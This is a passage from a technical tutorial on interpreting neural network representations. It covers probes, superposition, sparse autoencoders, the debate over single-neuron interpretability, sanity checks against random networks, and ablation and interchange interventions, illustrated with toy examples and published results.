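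The probe's weights are also easy to misread. Suppose the first dimension of a representation is the brightness of a photograph, which varies between −10 and 10, plus 1 if the mug in it is chipped. The second dimension is the brightness alone. The first dimension is nearly useless by itself because brightness varies far more than the 1 added for a chip. A probe can detect chips by subtracting the second dimension from the first, with weights in the proportion 1 to −1. The second dimension gets as much weight as the first, although it contains no information about chips. Chipping a mug and photographing it in the same light would change only the first dimension. The weights show how to read the property off the vector, but the property may move the vector in a different direction. An engineer can estimate that direction by subtracting the average vector of the intact mugs from the average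 vector of the chipped ones. In this example, brightness cancels out, which leaves a change in the first dimension only. An engineer who tried to make a repair by shifting vectors along the probe's weights would also alter the brightness they encode.

### Why meaning may lie along directions

Some training methods give the individual dimensions no special role. CLIP's encoders end in a linear step, and its training compares the resulting vectors only by cosine similarity. Rotating all the image and text vectors in the same way would change neither the similarities nor the loss. The training task therefore does not favour a representation that encodes stripes in dimension 98 over one that spreads them across every dimension.

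A single dimension is more likely to be meaningful when the network applies a nonlinear function to each dimension separately, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Rotating a vector before this step changes the result in a way that no later rotation can undo. Most image and language models apply a function of this kind to their hidden neurons.

A second reason to look beyond single dimensions is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property with its own direction. Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the first is present, with strength 1. The vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows only the first feature. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the readings after ReLU are ½,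 ½ and 0, so the network can still identify them, but at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel to the zero vector.

High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even among 100,000 random directions the closest pair would only reach about 0.14. The interference between features grows with the number *k* present at once, roughly as √(*k*/2048). With 20 features of strength 1 present, a typical reading is off by 0.1, which a network can tolerate, but with 500 it is off by 0.5. This kind of storage, called superposition, therefore depends on each input having only a few of the possible features. It also makes single dimensions harder to interpret, because every dimension contributes to many features and its top images may have nothing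 in common. Researchers call a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

Older statistical methods can find directions without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions, not necessarily perpendicular, whose values are statistically independent. Dey and colleagues first tried both on 28 artificial edge detectors built to vary in frequency, angle and phase. ICA found all three attributes, while PCA missed angle. They then applied both methods to the first two layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier whose neurons other researchers had catalogued by hand. With 16 components, ICA found all seven attributes they expected in each layer, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. People judged what each direction meant, and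 Dey and colleagues acknowledge that someone who expects an attribute is more likely to see it.

The same group later compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, they measured completeness by how much of the variation in the activations a few neurons or components capture and how strongly these affect what the network does, and interpretability with a user study. The leading principal components beat the most important neurons on all three measures. They were bound to do well on variation, because PCA by definition captures as much of it as any equal number of directions can. The effect on the network and the user study are better evidence against neurons, at least in AlexNet. But PCA can produce no more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot separate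 features in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to do this. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a representation *h* of 2,048 numbers, the dictionary might hold 32,768 directions *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of length 1. The autoencoder first computes an activation *f*<sub>*j*</sub> for each direction by multiplying *h* by a matrix, adding constants and applying ReLU. It then rebuilds the representation as *ĥ* = *c* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts the matrix, the constants and the dictionary to minimise

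$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the *f*<sub>*j*</sub> to zero. The engineer chooses λ. If λ is low, the autoencoder rebuilds *h* accurately but uses many directions for each input, and the individual directions are harder to interpret. If λ is high, it uses only a few directions and loses part of *h*.

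The penalty also shrinks the remaining activations. Suppose a representation contains one feature of strength *a*, whose direction is in the dictionary, and the autoencoder gives it an activation of *f*. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and every feature weaker than 0.1 is dropped. Some later versions avoid this by removing the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

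An autoencoder supplies directions without labels, so a person or a language model still has to interpret each one from its top examples. The method requires no list of properties in advance and often produces directions whose top examples are strikingly uniform. But the directions may omit much of what the activations encode. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the original activations at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's output usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024 and relies on extrapolation. Such omissions matter for debugging because the fault may lie in the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

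An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. The learned features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 directions, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs.

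The size of the dictionary affects which features it contains. In Anthropic's 2023 work *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, each for a different kind of base64. This is called feature splitting, and it is not necessarily an error, since "dog" and "poodle" are both reasonable categories. But the number of features an engineer finds, and whether "dog" is among them, can depend on the dictionary size.

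Absorption is a more serious problem, and it follows from the loss. Suppose an encoder stores "animal" and "dog" along two perpendicular directions of length 1. A photograph of a cat has the first, and a photograph of a dog has both. A dictionary with these two directions rebuilds both photographs perfectly, at a penalty of λ for the cat and 2λ for the dog. If the "dog" direction is replaced with one halfway between the two, the autoencoder can still rebuild the dog perfectly using only the new direction, with an activation of √2, so the dog's penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder toward the second dictionary, in which the "animal" feature is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. The feature's top images would all show animals, so looking at them would not reveal that it misses dogs.

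In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found, for example, that a language model feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S failed to activate on "short", because a feature for that particular word marked the first letter instead. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. An engineer can still treat a direction from a dictionary as a hypothesis about what the encoder represents. But the encoder may represent a property even if the feature for it does not activate on an image or is missing from the dictionary.

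### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread such examples. Cammarata had worked on them at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

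Nick Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026) describes how his team reached this view in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Earlier researchers had relied on constructed images, which tended to include whiskers and fur because the training set was full of cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the activations of its constructed images close to those that real photographs produce, and also examined what lowers the neuron's activation. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats raise it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. These observations favour the V over "cats or cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to flames. However, people can easily find a common feature in odd examples after seeing them, so the best evidence would be correct predictions of the neuron's response to images chosen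 in advance.

Cammarata also questions whether superposition explains why researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition would suggest. In a more extreme test, he cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. All ten were interpretable, and one combined ten detectors for curves at different angles.

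His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. He argues that most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron extends its job step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". That history helps explain the neuron's behavior, but an engineer who wants to predict when it fires still has to know all three cases.

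The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

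Potts's objection has lost some force since then, because more systematic measurements followed in November. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions and also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step of their language model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role, or one that far outweighs the others, although some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

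Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because one can understand most neurons individually and still not understand what they compute together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) asked how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read an explanation with that many parts, however clear each part is. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

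When debugging an encoder, it now makes sense to look at the neurons first, since this requires no second network and adds no reconstruction error. The new evidence applies most directly to layers that apply a nonlinearity to each neuron, and much less to vectors like CLIP's, which come from a linear mixture. If labelled examples of the suspected property are available, training on them usually works better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without any further training, and these generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

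## Checking an explanation against chance and new data

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situation. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for their number, and some matched by chance. An engineer who searches a representation for a dimension that tracks a property runs the same risk. If none of its 2,048 dimensions were related to chipped mugs, about 102 would still correlate with chips at the usual 5% significance threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0024%.

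Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem and that this correction will not solve it. They collect cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heatmaps still highlighted sensible parts of the image, probes recovered properties of sentences with surprisingly high accuracy, and sparse autoencoders produced features that seemed interpretable. Searches for the part of a small network responsible for a behaviour returned several incompatible answers. They also include causal abstraction, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted translation can map any explanation onto any network.

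In a small demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the word vectors in each sentence. Several principal components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is probably because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a word like "awful" shifts the average. Unlike the salmon's brain activity, this information is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned it.

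Their remedy is a test against random networks. Let *T* be the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*B*</sub> the results of the same analysis on *B* copies with random weights. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where # counts the random copies that do at least as well. Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 4.8%, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the coordinates of places, in a small language model called Pythia-160m, the last layers did. A failure here is weak evidence that the network learned nothing, since 20 copies make for a coarse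 test and BERT's advantage on sentiment grew in the later layers.

The implications of a failed check for debugging depend on the claim being tested. If a probe can read the hospital from a random encoder's vectors, its success on the trained encoder does not show that training taught the encoder to recognise hospitals. But the trained encoder's vectors still contain that information, and a downstream classifier can misuse it.

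Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. The researcher first fixes a set of questions *q* about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure *D* of error. An explanation *e* then has the average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

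and the researcher compares it with rival explanations and reports how uncertain the choice is. In the mug factory, "broken rims" and "green mats" have the same error on every available photograph, so the engineer would have to report a tie. Adding a question about sound mugs on the mat would break it.

### Make a claim that could fail

Rival explanations can be tested against each other only if they predict different things. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt complained that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They asked for falsifiable hypotheses, which some possible observation would refute, and showed how to strengthen one step by step. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to refute. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" could be refuted, but finding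 some means little without knowing how many to expect by chance. A better hypothesis is that removing selective neurons will lower test accuracy. Their strongest version also specifies the neurons, the images and the size of the effect, by predicting that removing neurons that respond to curves should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They pair it with a competing hypothesis that removing directions that combine many neurons would do more damage.

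A label such as "this dimension encodes broken rims" also becomes testable if the engineer predicts, before looking at the activations, that the dimension will be active on at least 80% of chipped mugs on a bare table and on fewer than 5% of unchipped mugs on the green mat.

### Repeat the analysis on a random network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by randomising the weights of an image classifier one layer after another, starting at the output. The most basic heatmap colours each pixel by the gradient, which measures how much a small change to that pixel would change the class score. These maps changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which colours broader regions using gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, did not change however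 many layers they randomised. For two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps dropped to zero almost at once. But the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. So a heatmap that outlines a zebra is weak evidence about dimension 98 unless the same method gives a different picture for a random network.

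The result of this check also depends on the test images. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, almost any method will highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports experiments on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, gave a visibly different map for a random network, and passed the check. An engineer should therefore use images for which correct maps of a trained and a random network would differ.

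In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge which marked words in a text activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores stayed near chance only in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence.

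The labels help explain this. In one random network, a feature whose top examples all activated on the word "small" got a label that began "Adjectives describing size". In another, a feature that activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" was labeled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Features that respond to a single word are easy to label and can arise without training, so Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, a difference that the label scores had not shown.

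*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, gives a more favourable picture. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders for the trained model score clearly higher than those for a random copy on most measures that use human-chosen concepts, but only slightly higher on automatic label scores. Even the clear differences are hard to interpret, because ordinary linear probes also do worse on a random model. The average label score therefore seems a poor way to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

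In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The labels for this second version were 88% accurate at predicting whether a feature was active, compared with 90% for a fully trained autoencoder. The second version also matched the fully trained one at editing facts, such as making a language model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it said was spoken in Paris.

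A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction that training chose, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular, a component that large allows for a lot of learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. These figures show that near-random dictionaries can do well on the standard tests, but not that training the dictionary adds nothing.

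### Give the probe a meaningless task

A probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has from the vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The inputs and possible answers were the same as in the real task, but the probe could only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

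| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons learned the meaningless tags nearly as well, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not do so reliably. Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity also reversed their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps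 a probe that memorises.

The method works for images too. Suppose the factory takes five photographs of each mug. The engineer labels each mug "chipped" or "sound" at random, trains a probe on four photographs of each mug and tests it on the fifth. High accuracy means the probe recognises individual mugs. If the engineer split the photographs the same way when probing for real chips, that probe could also have succeeded by recognising mugs, without detecting any chips. Testing it on mugs that were not in its training data prevents this.

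*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving every word a fixed random tag may create a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a random model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but the representation may still encode the property.

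### Change the dataset used for labelling

A labelling method can only use the concepts and images it is given. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used NetDissect to label the same neurons of a scene classifier with two different collections of annotated images, ADE20k and Pascal. NetDissect assigns a neuron the annotated concept that best matches its high activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted-plant".

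Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether a neuron given different labels with Pascal and ADE20k, such as "horse" and "pool table" for neuron 239, responds to both concepts. They found that a concept chosen with one image collection usually scored below the method's own threshold on the other. They suspect that differences between the collections cause this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. When they explained whole predictions instead of neurons, "dog" was important for recognising a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

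Directions were no more stable. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes for 32 concepts on each collection. The probes detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. An engineer who tried to remove bags from the representation using one collection's "bag" direction would leave the other's almost unchanged.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelling with images similar to those the network was trained on. For debugging, it makes sense to add images from the setting where the system fails, because a label may not hold outside the collection used to produce it. If the label changes between collections, the engineer should look at the images that caused the change.

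### Predict activations from the label alone

A correct label should let someone who has not seen the activations predict them on new inputs. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold for "active" and then runs 10,000 new images through an encoder, and one dimension is active on 400 of them. The label "striped animals" fits nine of the ten images with the highest activation. But only 100 of the 10,000 images show striped animals, and the dimension is active on 80 of these. Precision is the share of images fitting the label on which the dimension is active, 80/100 = 80%. Recall is the share of active images that the label fits, 80/400 = 20%. The other 320 active images might show fences, shirts and window blinds.

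| Label | Images it fits | Active among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped animals | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Stripes | 500 | 380 | 76% | 95% |
| Patterned surfaces | 5,000 | 396 | 8% | 99% |

All three labels would fit at least nine of the top ten images, so those images cannot be used to choose between the labels. Recall alone would favour "patterned surfaces", which fits half of the collection. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether measures detect when a label becomes too generic, and recall failed every time. Plain accuracy is also misleading. "Striped animals" predicts the dimension's state correctly on 9,660 of the 10,000 images, or 96.6%, but a label that fits no image would reach 96%.

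To avoid this problem, Korznikov and colleagues test each label on equal numbers of active and inactive inputs. A language model writes the label from up to 15 strongly activating passages. Another model then uses the label to classify 50 passages that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. On this balanced test, "striped animals" would score only about 60%.

But a balanced sample makes it hard to detect the opposite mistake, in which the label fits inactive images. The label "stripes" wrongly fits 120 of the 9,600 inactive images, so a random sample of 50 inactive images would contain fewer than one of them on average. The label's precision would then appear to be about 99% instead of 76%. The inactive images therefore need to include near misses, which in this case are striped objects that do not activate the dimension. For the feature that Heap and colleagues'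 system labelled "adjectives describing size", a near miss would be a sentence that contains "large" or "tiny" but does not activate the feature.

### Sort the failures by cause

An engineer cannot tell from a low score what to repair, because the language model may have overlooked a pattern in the examples, or there may be no pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people distinguish these cases for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Three language models describe each feature independently, and each description receives three scores for how well it separates activating from non-activating text. A person then sorts the features in three stages.

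In the first stage, the person compares pairs of features with similar directions. For example, one feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by reading the two features' examples side by side. In the second stage, the person checks whether the remaining features' descriptions match their examples. In the third, the person investigates why a description failed. Each feature ends up in one of five categories.

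| Category | Finding | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | No fault found |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The examples share no pattern | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | Describing model |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | Describing model |

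Since nobody can inspect every feature, DECODE trains a classifier on a person's decisions and applies it to the rest. Kim and colleagues had three experts use DECODE to sort all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. Each expert spent about two hours making 138 to 168 decisions by hand. They put 45–51% of the features in the well-explained category and 43–46% in noisy activation. If these results are right, better prompts for the describing models would fix few of the failures. The experts' totals for missed syntax varied much more, from 70 to 1,187 features.

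To measure the quality of the sorting, one of the researchers classified 233 features with help from a language model, without seeing the experts' choices. Agreement with these labels was measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results over the five categories. Sorting by the automatic scores alone reached 0.36, the individual experts' sessions reached 0.37 to 0.41, and all three sessions combined reached 0.62. The gap between scores and experts was largest for noisy features. The automatic rule identified only 10% of them and labeled 58% as well explained, while the experts identified 67–87%.

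The figure of 0.62 is less encouraging than it looks because it is based entirely on human decisions. At least one expert had sorted each of the 233 features by hand, and combining the experts replaced the classifier's predictions with those decisions. For each expert separately, human decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's predictions only 0.23 to 0.29. The test features were probably harder than average for the classifier, because DECODE sends ambiguous cases to people. Still, the classifier produced almost all of the 16,384 final labels. These may be good enough to identify the most common kind of failure, but an engineer should not rely on a single label to diagnose a particular feature.

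The descriptions could also mislead the experts. One expert read a summary of the descriptions before looking at the examples, searched for the concept "missing" in one feature's examples, and rejected the label after finding few matches. On a closer look, the expert found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same happened with two other features. The two experts who studied the examples first did not have this problem.

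The function of some features, such as the "John" neuron in Llama, is clear only from their output. Even someone who reads examples carefully may call such a feature noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their outputs may need their own category. An engineer has to look at how a feature affects the rest of the network to recognise one of these.

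## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Suppose an encoder receives photographs of signs. Let *s* be 1 for a round sign and 0 for a square one, and let *t* be 1 for a sign with printed text and 0 for a blank one. The representation has two dimensions, *h*<sub>1</sub> = *s* + *t* and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *s* − *t*, and a downstream model computes *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> = 2*s*. A linear probe can perfectly recover whether a sign has text, since (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>)/2 = *t*. But text doesn't affect the output, because it raises *h*<sub>1</sub> and lowers *h*<sub>2</sub> by the same amount, and the model adds the two.

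An engineer might check this by setting *h*<sub>1</sub> to zero and wrongly conclude that text matters. The output becomes *s* − *t* only because the intervention removes one of two text terms that normally cancel. Text moves the representation along the direction (1, −1), so the engineer should remove that direction instead. Doing so leaves (*s*, *s*), and the output is still 2*s*.

| Sign | Representation | Output | With *h*<sub>1</sub> set to zero | Output | Without the text direction | Output |
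|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, blank | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Square, text | (1, −1) | 0 | (0, −1) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Round, blank | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Round, text | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a similar case in a language model. Two features both activated on the question "What is the color of grass?", had top examples about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the question asked for the code that web pages use for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A model can therefore use a feature on one input but not on another where the feature is just as active.

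It is hard to predict from descriptions of features which ones matter. Anthropic gave a language model ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to find the one in each group whose suppression changed an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the examples that most strongly activated each feature. The score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Testing whether a model uses a feature still requires intervening on that feature.

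### Removing a direction

Ablation is the simplest intervention. To remove a direction *v* of length 1, the engineer replaces the representation *h* with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

and runs the rest of the model. A common variant sets *v*·*h* to its average instead of zero. If the output changes, the rest of the model is sensitive to the removal, but the reason may not be that it normally uses the information.

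Ablation can produce activations that no real input produces. Setting *h*<sub>1</sub> to zero turns a round, blank sign into (0, 1), which no photograph of a sign produces. Setting *h*<sub>1</sub> to its average doesn't help here, because if the four kinds of sign are equally common, the average is 1, and two of them become (1, 0), which no photograph produces either. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), raise this objection to tests that delete a concept and count the resulting errors. A nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar activations, so the errors may have little to do with the concept. They add that nobody knows which replacement value deletes a concept completely while leaving the others intact.

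Ablation can also miss information that the model does use. Suppose two neurons both hold *s* and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one changes nothing, so an engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that in large language models, some normally inactive components take over when an earlier component is removed. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information, unless the engineer has also looked for copies and backups.

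### Copying and adding

The interchange interventions used to test causal abstractions avoid the choice of a replacement value, because they copy activations from another input. If a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after an engineer copies in one component's activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that component probably carries the location. The engineer can also copy a single direction from input *A* to input *B*:

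$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

In the sign example, copying the text direction from a printed sign to a round, blank one changes the blank sign's representation from (1, 1) to (2, 0). A round sign with text has the same representation, and the output correctly stays at 2.

Copying the wrong part can still produce an impossible combination of values that are each possible. For example, taking *h*<sub>1</sub> = 2 from a round sign with text and inserting it into a square sign with text gives (2, −1). In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that if the representations of a class fill nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, combining coordinates from some pair of points gives a point outside that shape. In a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with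 the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also found in practice that adding the average difference between two groups, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and copying learned directions all pushed activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if the rest of the model ignores it. It is harmful when it switches on part of the network that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if the units' total activity is above zero. Each class has two possible representations, and the third unit is inactive in all four. To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the classes. The network then classifies both B representations as A, but one of them only because the third unit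 becomes active, while the units that normally identify class A stay at zero. The intervention's success shows that the added direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it to distinguish the classes.

The damage may also stay hidden. In an extension of the example, the stray activity has no visible effect in most contexts, but in others it combines with a later signal and produces a third class. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts. When they penalized unnatural activations during the search for a direction, the activations stayed closer to natural ones and accuracy did not fall. They warn that an intervention can keep activations close to natural ones and still activate a silent unit.

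### Erasing a property

If the engineer has a property in mind but no particular direction, they can erase everything a linear probe could use to detect it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear probe for the property, remove the directions it relies on, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes do little better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measure how much worse the model performs its own task.

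They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
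| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
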